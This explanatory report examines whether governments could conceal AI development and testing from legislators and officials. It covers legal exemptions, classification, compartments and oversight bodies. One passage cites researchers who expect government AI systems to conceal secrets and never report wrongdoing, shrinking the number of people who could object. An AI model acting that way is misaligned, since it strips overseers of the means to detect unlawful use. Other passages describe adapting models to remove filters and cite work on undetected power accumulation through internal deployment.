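# Whether governments could secretly break AI testing rules without legislators and officials finding out

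## What a concealed government AI programme would be

A concealed government AI programme is AI development or testing that a government hides from people entitled to know about it, while the systems it openly deploys follow testing rules. These rules are laws, treaties or orders that require someone to evaluate, report or approve an AI system before or during its development or use. Whether a state could hide such a programme from its own legislators and officials depends partly on the law, which determines who has a right to know. It also depends on how well the state can hide the computers, money and staff the programme needs, since all of them leave traces that somebody may come across.

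Suppose a country's law says that every government AI system must pass an evaluation at a national testing institute before anyone uses it or runs trials with it, and that each ministry must give parliament a yearly list of its systems. The interior ministry deploys three systems that passed: a translator, a tool that searches case files and a program that schedules patrols. In a separate building, on computers with no link to the ordinary network, forty staff work on a fourth system and several variants of it. They took a powerful commercial model, trained it further on police and intelligence files, and now test how well it breaks into computer networks and picks individuals out of bulk data. The institute has never seen this system, and the yearly list omits it. A member of parliament who checked the list line by line would find no error in the three entries.

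The hidden part of this arrangement is invented, but the open part resembles ordinary practice. The Pentagon keeps a list of AI tools that its staff may use for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the list in August 2026 after months of security testing.

### Basic terms

The ministry's fourth system began as a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. DefenseScoop (2026) describes frontier AI as the most advanced large-scale models, which could transform military operations but carry risks ranging from ethical dilemmas to existential threats. A frontier model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters. During training, a program processes enormous amounts of text or images and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts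 the material well.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For language models, a common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure is useful to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

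Evaluation means structured testing of a model's abilities and behaviour. Testers might set it hacking exercises, ask it for help with a weapon or use prompts to try to get past its safeguards, and then score the results. The forty staff in the example are doing this, but no one independent of the ministry is testing their system.

Deployment is putting a system into actual use, and "internal deployment" is use only inside the organisation that holds it. The boundary between a trial and a deployment can be unclear. If the fourth system runs on real case files and an officer acts on a name it produces, the ministry can call that an experiment, but the person named can reasonably call it deployment. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists how to distinguish dangerous government uses of AI from merely experimental ones among the questions legal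 scholars have yet to answer.

Classification restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. The main American levels are confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon also grades its computer environments. Its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, handles data at Impact Level 5, which covers controlled but unclassified material. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term, according to Breaking Defense (2026). iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks* lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the uses of classified networks. Classification does not determine whether a system is legal, because a classified system can go through every required test in front of cleared examiners, and a ministry can unlawfully fail to report an unclassified one.

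### Lawful secrecy, domestic breach and treaty breach

Whether the ministry has done anything wrong depends on details the example leaves out. If the testing law has a national security exemption, a clause that takes military, intelligence or national security activity out of its scope, the fourth system may be entirely lawful. Secrecy under such exemptions is common. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that intelligence agencies use advanced AI processing almost entirely in secret and, using Britain as its example, that governments exempt these agencies from many rules even when they regulate AI. An agency that stays within an exemption breaks no testing rule, even if one thinks the exemption far too wide. But an exemption from testing does not automatically remove any separate duty to tell a parliamentary committee about spending or operations. A ministry that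 stays silent despite such a duty is running a concealed programme, even though it had no obligations to the testing institute.

If the exemption instead covers only the intelligence service and not the interior ministry, the same fourth system breaks domestic law from its first trial, and the secrecy of the building is no defence. In practice, the ministry's lawyers would probably have written an opinion arguing that the exemption does apply. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem for the United States. They ask whether Congress or the executive should reform the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, so that biased opinions cannot clear harmful uses of AI. If the opinion is also secret, outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers were right that the programme is lawful.

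A secret AI programme can breach an international agreement only if the state has made one that covers it. Suppose a country has promised its neighbours that it will declare every data centre above a certain size, or admit inspectors whenever it trains a model above a certain amount of compute. A secret programme that broke this promise would put the state in breach towards the other parties even if its parliament had approved the programme in closed session and its courts had upheld it, because treaty law does not accept domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. A programme can also violate domestic law when no treaty covers it. A government that ignores a non-binding declaration may lose credibility abroad, but it has broken no legal obligation.

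In public argument, people tend to use "illegal" or "secret" for programmes that rely on a legal exemption, break domestic law or breach a treaty. This obscures what anyone could do about each one. Only legislation can narrow an exemption. A prosecutor or a court can act on a breach of domestic law, and a breach of a treaty is mostly a matter for the other states that signed it.

### Who might know

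Governments hide programmes from particular people, and rarely from everyone. The table lists the main observers of the ministry's fourth system. Legal powers vary by country, so the entries describe typical positions.

| Observer | How word might arrive | What the observer could do |
|---|---|---|
| The full legislature | The yearly list, budget papers, questions to ministers | Hold hearings, refuse money, change the law |
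| A few briefed leaders | A closed briefing from the executive | Object in private, with little freedom to tell colleagues |
| Officials outside the programme, such as the testing institute, auditors or an inspector general | Audits, complaints from staff, records of purchases | Investigate, report to the head of the agency or to legislators |
| Courts | A case that someone else brings | Order disclosure or stop the activity |
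| The public, including journalists | Leaks, freedom-of-information requests | Publish, campaign, vote, sue |
| Other states | Satellites, intercepted signals, spies, treaty inspections | Protest, retaliate or say nothing |

These observers may find out in any order. A foreign intelligence service may photograph the building and correctly infer its purpose while the country's own parliament unknowingly approves the funding. The foreign service may then keep quiet to protect its methods. In the United States, the president may brief only eight congressional leaders, the "Gang of Eight", on the most sensitive covert actions, leaving the rest of Congress uninformed. Whether a government could keep a programme secret therefore depends on whom it is trying to keep it from.

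The table omits the programme's own staff because they already know about it, but the people it lists have often found out through staff. O'Keefe and colleagues name the My Lai massacre, Abu Ghraib and the Snowden disclosures among scandals that surfaced only because employees or officers spoke up. They worry that AI will shrink this group. If software does the work of thirty of the ministry's forty staff, thirty fewer people can object, and they expect government AI systems by default to guard secrets and never report wrongdoing. They also describe a "double black box", in which national security secrecy closes off systems that even their makers find hard to interpret. Their essay is a research agenda, and much of this is reasoned prediction. They ask, but do not answer, whether inspectors general and similar bodies can oversee such systems.

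Governments can also disclose less about programmes they openly acknowledge. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November 2026 that the Pentagon's main AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, had cut the leadership page of its website to two names. Spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven Smart System, its flagship command and intelligence software. Nothing in that account points to a concealed programme, but a legislator's aide now has to call to find out whom to ask.

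### Three ways to obtain a secret system

A government that wanted a fourth system could train one from scratch, adapt a commercial model on its own premises, or pay a contractor to do the work.

Training a model from scratch takes more resources than any other option. It requires trillions of tokens of data, specialist staff that few governments employ, and thousands of advanced chips running for weeks or months, along with the electricity to power them. Two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre did this openly and released their language model, Apertus, in September 2025, though it did not match the strongest commercial models of the time. The American military's publicly known arrangements start from models that companies have already built.

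Adaptation means changing a finished model. Staff may train it further on a smaller body of data, alter its standing instructions, remove filters or connect it to other software. By the same rule of thumb, further training of a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used in the original training. Changes to instructions or filters take no training compute. This is the route in the invented example, and I expect any ministry that wants to stay small to prefer it, because a rule that triggers on the compute of a new training run could miss the fourth system.

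Open examples of adaptation are easy to find. ChatGPT Mil, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for unclassified military work, keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it to train models, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was planning to go further and let companies such as OpenAI or xAI train military versions of their models on classified data (summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*). Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents and answer questions about them, but did not learn from them. Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of the model and the classified data. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials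 planned to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

Whether a model only reads secret documents or is trained on them matters for oversight. An April article in Fortune (2026) compares such training to a law firm training its own copy of a chatbot on all its case documents, which produces an assistant familiar with the firm's affairs. A military model would absorb surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the same way. The model itself would then presumably need protection as a secret, so an outside institute without cleared staff could not examine it. However, the March report described this training as a plan under discussion, not as already under way.

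Adaptation can also change the behaviour that earlier tests measured. Commercial models decline some requests because their makers train them to. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A safety evaluation of the ordinary product gives little information about a version that seldom refuses.

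A government that contracts the work out needs money and a supplier's staff in place of most of its own inputs. Contracting often overlaps with adaptation, as it did in the March plan. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of AI tools, which became the basis for tools now on its classified networks. The deals were public from the start, but the Pentagon's terms with the companies were not made public at that point. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published some fourteen months after the signing.

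The Pentagon itself has announced later steps. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as suppliers to the Pentagon's classified networks from May 2026. Oracle joined them the same day.

Using a contractor involves people whom the government does not fully control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, may not use its services without a new agreement, so at least some people at the company would have to know of any such use. Anthropic went further and insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon rejected them, and the dispute became public and went to court. *DOD poised to move all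 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September 2026. A company's objection can therefore make a dispute public without stopping the work, at least where competitors will accept the government's terms.

### Whether anyone has proved a case

All of these activities are partly secret, but none is a proven breach of a testing rule. Proof would require something like a court ruling, an official inquiry or an admission showing that a rule covered a particular system and that the government evaded it. A limited search of news since June 2026 found no such case. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the nearest result, a lawsuit against US federal agencies over an unpublished framework for testing frontier models.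 The suit concerns what the agencies have failed to disclose, and its allegations are unproven.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence either way. A well-hidden programme would leave no public record, and a government that is not bound by any testing rule cannot break one.

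## Which AI testing rules bind governments and which exempt them

A testing rule covers a secret government programme only if it binds public bodies, includes security work and applies before the system is used. Hardly any rule now in force meets all three conditions. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention bind public authorities, but both exempt national security and most laboratory work. American guidance for federal agencies excludes national security systems, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 puts under separate rules that are so far largely unpublished. The state laws of California, New York and Illinois bind the companies that develop models.

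### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act treats public authorities much like companies. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", a term that includes a public authority that develops or commissions an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. This covers systems for the authority's own use, so a police force that builds a tool and never sells it is still a provider. An annex lists high-risk uses, including state functions such as law enforcement, border control and the courts. Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must assess its risks, test it, document it and register it. The EU has postponed these duties, so they don't yet apply, but the Act's bans already do. One of them forbids using only a profile of a person to predict that they will commit a crime.

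Article 2(3) removes much of this coverage by exempting AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation does the work. A private contractor working only for an army is therefore exempt. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the Act does apply to a military system later used for law enforcement, even temporarily, and to a system built for both purposes from the start. An intelligence service's tool therefore falls under the Act if the service lends it to the police for ordinary investigations.

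The scope of the exemption depends partly on who decides what counts as national security. Article 2(3) also provides that the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, which governments tend to read broadly. The EU's Court of Justice has read them more narrowly. In a 2020 case that Privacy International brought over British bulk data collection, it held that a national security aim does not by itself put a measure outside EU law. But the case concerned orders to telephone and internet companies, which the court distinguished from measures that a state carries out with its own staff and equipment. An interior ministry working alone in its own building is closer to the second situation.

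Article 2(6) also exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) is broader, exempting any research, testing or development done before a system reaches the market or goes into service, although other EU law, including data protection law, still applies.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Under Article 60, anyone who wants to test a high-risk system this way must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, get its approval and register the trial. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out tacit approval. Trials of police, migration and border systems are registered in a closed part of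 the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, so a member of parliament would not find them there even if the ministry had obeyed every rule.

The Act contains one duty that can start during training. The provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks once training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once it becomes clear that it will. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a state that never releases its model can argue that it owes no notice. Adapting an existing model is even less likely to trigger the duty. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only when, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.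 The invented ministry's further training would use far less than that.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention binds only states that ratify it. Those states must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on the authorities' behalf. Where appropriate, they must have AI systems tested before first use and again after significant modification. The requirement to test again after modification would cover an adapted commercial model that falls outside the EU's compute figures.

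Article 3 sets the limits, and it treats defence, national security and research differently:

- Matters of national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
- A state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions and processes.
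- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside scope, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The convention's national security condition gives critics of a concealed programme an argument they do not have under the AI Act. A government that hides a programme from a parliament entitled to know about it is hard to describe as respecting democratic institutions. Critics would struggle to enforce this argument, because the convention relies on reports by the parties and a conference of the parties, and creates no inspectorate or court. Its research exemption is also narrower than the AI Act's, because it depends on what a test could do to people, not on whether the test takes place in a laboratory. Testing a system on real police files could therefore fall outside the exemption even before any officer sees a result.

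### American guidance for civilian agencies

In the United States, the main testing rule for federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. M-25-21 covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, but its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and provide human oversight. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and small, time-limited pilots are exempt if that officer tracks them. Agencies compile a yearly inventory of their AI uses and publish a version of it, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies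 do not have to.

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. Federal law defines such systems partly by function, as those that carry out intelligence or code-breaking work, command military forces, form part of a weapon or directly serve military or intelligence missions. The definition also covers any system that an agency protects at all times under the procedures for classified information. This matters for concealment because an American agency can move a system out of the civilian guidance by handling it as classified, whereas a ministry in the EU has to show that its purpose is exclusively national security.

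The executive order that governs classification forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment. However, someone would have to challenge the classification, and the people best placed to do so are the officials who already have access to the information.

### NSPM-11 and national security systems

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, governs systems on the other side of that line. It applies to the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops, deploys or uses national security systems or has a national security role.

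NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024 (the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A framework published with NSM-25 contained the detailed duties. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, the framework banned certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum risk-management practices. It also required agencies to keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses, which gave auditors a list to check. NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", and EPIC objects that nothing comparable replaces the framework.

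Under the new memorandum, agencies should first adapt commercial or open-source technology, but they may customise a commercial product or build their own AI where security or mission limits make commercial products unsuitable. The public text sets no compute threshold for such work and does not require agencies to notify anyone when they start. An American agency that trained its own model in secret would therefore be acting within the president's policy, at least in choosing to build it. But agencies must share internally developed technology across the national security enterprise where possible, and the memorandum orders joint exchanges of data and models accessible from several classified networks. If agencies comply, more officials outside each programme will know what it has made.

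NSPM-11 requires "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable (its behaviour can be directed towards set objectives) and controllable (staff can monitor it and correct it). The public text does not specify when an agency must test or what result would stop a system, and it does not require the testers to be independent of the agency. NSPM-11 also forbids developing or using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It is useful that the ban covers development as well as use, but it applies only to conduct that was already unlawful or unauthorised, so its effect depends on who interprets the law.

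NSPM-11 makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not mention Congress or inspectors general. Everyone it names to receive a document or report works for the president, and a closing clause prevents anyone from enforcing the memorandum in court. The Committee on National Security Systems, which must help write the detailed governance policy, is also part of the executive branch. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its members include representatives of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and OMB. Statutes may still require agencies to tell Congress about their programmes, but NSPM-11 adds no such duty.

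#### The missing documents

NSPM-11 gave officials 90 or 120 days to produce the documents that would turn its principles into rules, and both deadlines have passed. The table lists the documents that matter most for testing.

| Document or measure | Who must produce it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update of the directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War | 3 September 2026 |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and the OMB director | 3 September 2026 |
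| Classified annex on sensitive national security issues | Not named | 3 September 2026 |
| Roadmap for secure computing facilities and an AI test range | The president's science adviser and the OMB director | 3 September 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI | Secretary of War, through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the director of national intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
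| Joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | Director of national intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |

A limited search in early October 2026 found none of these in public. That does not show that officials missed the deadlines. The annex is secret by design, and the testing methods go to two White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate", at whatever classification level suits them. The test range also depends on money from Congress. Whether or not officials met the deadlines, an outsider cannot compare an agency's testing with the standard, because the standard is not public.

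Other parts of the memorandum have moved ahead more visibly. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) links the memorandum to reorganisations at the NSA and the CIA. The NSA planned to start setting up new mission centres in October, including one for AI, and the CIA has opened an office to deal with commercial suppliers.

#### Continuity, assurance and doubt

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, contains assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, considers its system of assurance workable. Under Biden, companies volunteered their frontier models for testing by a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The new policy moves testing inside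 the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of their contracts. Section 3 of the memorandum deals with suppliers who break the terms. Nguyen expects independent evaluation, standard methods and a test range to make the standard effective. He also argues that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance, and wants Congress to write the main elements into law.

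Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, finds more continuity with NSM-25 than change. In his view, experts from both parties have long supported keeping human commanders responsible for AI. He has doubts about implementation, citing concerns that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules Congress sets. He argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

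The two assessments are compatible, but Horowitz's doubt matters more when a programme is concealed. In-house testing could find that a system is unreliable or insecure, but it offers little protection when the agency head responsible for the testing also wants the programme hidden. Nguyen expects officials to build independence into the system, but the text does not require it.

Opinions differ more sharply on whether the memorandum tightened or loosened the rules. EPIC thinks it removed guardrails. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees it and that month's Executive Order 14409 as a turn toward caution, citing the testing requirement as a departure from earlier guidance. Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's 2025 orders, which set out to dismantle regulation, while EPIC compares it with the Biden framework. For national security systems, EPIC's comparison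 fits better because NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25 and its framework.

### A weapons rule that starts at development

One American rule applies before a system exists. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, assigns responsibilities for developing as well as using autonomous functions in weapons. It requires senior Pentagon officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The first approval means that a record exists and some people know about the weapon years before anyone uses it.

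The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, so a program that breaks into networks would not need the approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A statute listed in the legal database AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, concerns notification of waivers and adds provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

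The update that NSPM-11 orders may change all of this. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition determines which projects need approval, so a narrower one would exempt some of them from the directive without a waiver.

Pentagon officials approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action while humans monitor it, whereas a human starts it in current practice. The document is unclassified but unreleased, so the public cannot check whether the military follows it. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets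 autonomously. Targeting doctrine is related to AI testing rules but is not itself a testing rule, and nothing in the report suggests a breach.

### State laws, China and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which few laws address so directly.

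The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and its duties do not apply where they strictly conflict with a federal contract. Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses similar thresholds and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's law also binds developers. These states could do little more about a secret federal programme, because US constitutional law bars states from regulating the federal government's own operations.

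China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. Article 2 exempts organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and a secret state programme would fit that description.

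Britain has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests companies' models under voluntary arrangements. Government policy requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public, with exemptions for national security. The Ministry of Defence also has an internal directive on dependable AI. The executive issued both sets of rules to itself, so ministers and auditors would deal with a breach before any court did.

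### Why release triggers miss development

Legislators have reasons for tying duties to sale or deployment. A product is most likely to harm the public once it is in use, and a regulator can usually tell that a company has released something. Researchers also need freedom to build things that never leave the laboratory, and nobody can fully test a model that does not exist yet. The duties eventually apply to an ordinary company because it has to sell its product. But a government could train a system, test it for years and then use it secretly without ever selling or announcing it, so a rule that applies only after release would never cover that system.

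The fullest study of this problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, concerns companies. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They argue that the most capable systems will first exist inside AI companies, which may keep some of them there for their whole working life. Outsiders would then know least about the most important systems. One danger Stix and colleagues examine is that whoever controls such systems could accumulate power undetected and disrupt democratic institutions.

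They also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions expressly include internal use. The gap is therefore smaller than it first appears. A ministry whose officers use a secret tool may well have deployed it in the legal sense, even if nobody outside the ministry has access.

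This is of limited help against a concealed programme. Stix and colleagues describe what the words could mean under specific interpretations, and a ministry with something to hide would choose the narrow one. Even under the broadest meaning of "deploy", a system is deployed only once someone can use it. A rule that starts at deployment therefore does not cover training, adaptation or laboratory testing, which come earlier.

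The report largely sets government programmes aside. In a footnote, Stix and colleagues mention that companies might merge with future government projects or come under partial state control, and they expect many of the same concerns to remain. Under their definition, a ministry that adapts and uses a model in-house has deployed it internally, while a contractor that develops the same system for the ministry has supplied an outside customer. California similarly counts making a frontier model available to a third party as deployment, and a developer that does this with a new or substantially modified model must publish a report about it. Contracting out could therefore trigger duties that in-house work avoids, unless those duties strictly conflict with a federal contract.

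Safety rules can also apply before release. Stix and colleagues compared AI with other dangerous fields, including biological agents, novel chemicals and pesticides, and found risk evaluations and limits on access and use within organisations. For example, American rules on the most dangerous germs and toxins require laboratories, including government ones, to register before holding them. Such a rule is harder to write for AI models. Legislators can list germs by name, but they have to describe a model by its training compute or abilities, and adapting a model can change its abilities while adding little to its training compute.

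### The ministry's secret tests under each regime

The table shows how each regime's rules apply to the invented interior ministry's fourth system, the commercial model adapted with police and intelligence files. It treats the ministry as part of a country under each regime in turn, or as a federal agency in the American cases. It separates closed tests inside the building from a trial in which an officer acts on a name the system produces.

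| Regime | Closed tests inside the building | An officer acts on a name |
|---|---|---|
| The invented country's testing law | Breach | Breach |
| EU AI Act | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Breach once the high-risk duties apply; exempt if the purpose is exclusively national security |
| Council of Europe convention | Exempt, unless the tests could interfere with people's rights | Breach if the state required no assessment or testing; exempt for defence, and for national security if the state chooses |
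| M-25-21, for a civilian system | Testing duties do not apply yet; possible breach if the yearly inventory leaves the system out | Breach if the use is high-impact, unless it is a tracked pilot or has a waiver |
| NSPM-11, for a national security system | Exempt from the civilian guidance; no breach of the public text if the agency tests the system itself | Same, if the use is otherwise lawful |
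| California, New York and Illinois laws | Unregulated for the ministry; the model's supplier has duties of its own | Unregulated for the ministry |
| China's generative AI measures | Unregulated, with no service to the public | Unregulated |
| Britain | Unregulated by any AI statute | Unregulated by any AI statute, though data protection and other laws apply |

The invented law is the strictest in the table because it applies from the first trial and has no exception for closed tests. The real regimes mostly exempt the closed tests or leave them unregulated. When a test is exempt, the testing institute has no right to see the work, but whether the ministry could lawfully put police files into a model still depends on data protection and surveillance law.

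In the EU, the outcome would depend mostly on the intelligence files, which the ministry would argue make the whole project a matter of national security. A regulator would answer that the ministry also tests the system on ordinary police work, so the purpose is not exclusively national security. The Act's text favors the regulator, but the regulator could make this argument only after learning that the system exists. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include breaking into networks, so the ministry could keep developing the system's hacking ability without ever becoming subject to the high-risk duties.

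In the United States, the rules that apply could depend on whether the agency handles the system as classified. M-25-21 would require testing and an impact assessment before a civilian agency deployed an unclassified tool that flags suspects. If the agency instead kept the same tool under classified procedures at all times, M-25-21 would no longer apply, and the forty staff's own hacking tests could count towards the testing that NSPM-11 requires.

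## What legislators and officials are told about secret programmes

American law requires agencies to tell someone in Congress about almost every kind of specially protected secret programme. But they often have to tell only a few committees, eight leaders or, for some programmes, just four people. The people told rely mostly on the agency's own description and have limited means of checking it.

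If an American agency ran the invented ministry's fourth system and kept it classified, news of it would have to pass from the forty staff through the agency's managers, lawyers and auditors to reach a legislator. It could stop at any of these points.

### Compartments and the officials they exclude

For the most sensitive work, agencies add a compartment to ordinary classification. A compartment is essentially a list of people the programme's managers have admitted, and someone with a top secret clearance who is not on the list may not even get confirmation that the programme exists. The Pentagon calls these special access programmes, and the intelligence agencies call theirs controlled access programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community*, one justification for creating a controlled access programme is an exceptional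 threat to specific information that the normal access criteria would not protect.

Access depends on need, so high rank does not guarantee it. Ministers can be left out, as most of the British cabinet was during Chevaline, a secret upgrade of the country's nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safety testers are in a weaker position than ministers because they cannot give orders to anyone in the programme. A testing institute could hire cleared staff and buy approved computers, but a manager of the fourth system would still have to add the institute's staff to the access list.

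The agency's chief AI officer, who grants waivers and tracks pilots under M-25-21, may be outside the compartment too. Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails* examined the Biden-era guidance that M-25-21 replaced and warned that an office that both implements and oversees the rules can become a single point of failure. Many of these officers also held another operational job. The Department of Homeland Security's $107 billion budget request included only $9.9 million to set up such an office.

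Even officials with access may not understand what they are shown. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from Ashley Deeks's 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, cites a commission created by Congress whose staff interviewed officials at many levels. Those officials freely admitted that they did not grasp basic AI concepts. The commission finished its work in 2021, and most officials have probably used a chatbot since then, but that would not help them much in judging whether a test of the fourth system's hacking ability was well designed.

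### Secret legal interpretations

Before the programme starts, its managers will probably want a lawyer to confirm that it is legal. If the question is important enough, it may go to the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding. For example, an opinion that the fourth system counts as a national security system would settle which testing rules the agency followed. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has long tracked government secrecy, notes that critics often call the office's unreleased opinions "secret law".

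Congress can partly overcome this secrecy by requesting information. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires agencies to give the intelligence committees, on request, any material about an intelligence activity, including its legal basis. Congress added the words about legal basis in 2010. But a committee has to know about an activity before it can ask, and agencies have sometimes resisted requests. The Obama administration withheld its legal opinions on killing an American citizen abroad until February 2013, when it showed them to the intelligence committees while the Senate was considering Obama's nominee to run the CIA.

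Government lawyers may also get the facts wrong. Deeks recalls that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, misunderstood how some of the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the court that supervises such surveillance. Those tools did not involve AI, but Deeks expects such errors to become common with neural networks, because lawyers will find it harder to trace what data a system was trained on or which factors affect its output. With the fourth system, for example, lawyers might not know whether the training files included material that police had collected without a required warrant.

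### Inspectors general

Inspectors general are the auditors most likely to come across a hidden programme from inside. The Pentagon's inspector general has especially strong access rights. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* describes a departmental instruction that bars any officer, employee or contractor from denying the office access to records. Only the defense secretary can limit access to certain intelligence and other sensitive matters, and must then justify the decision to Congress.

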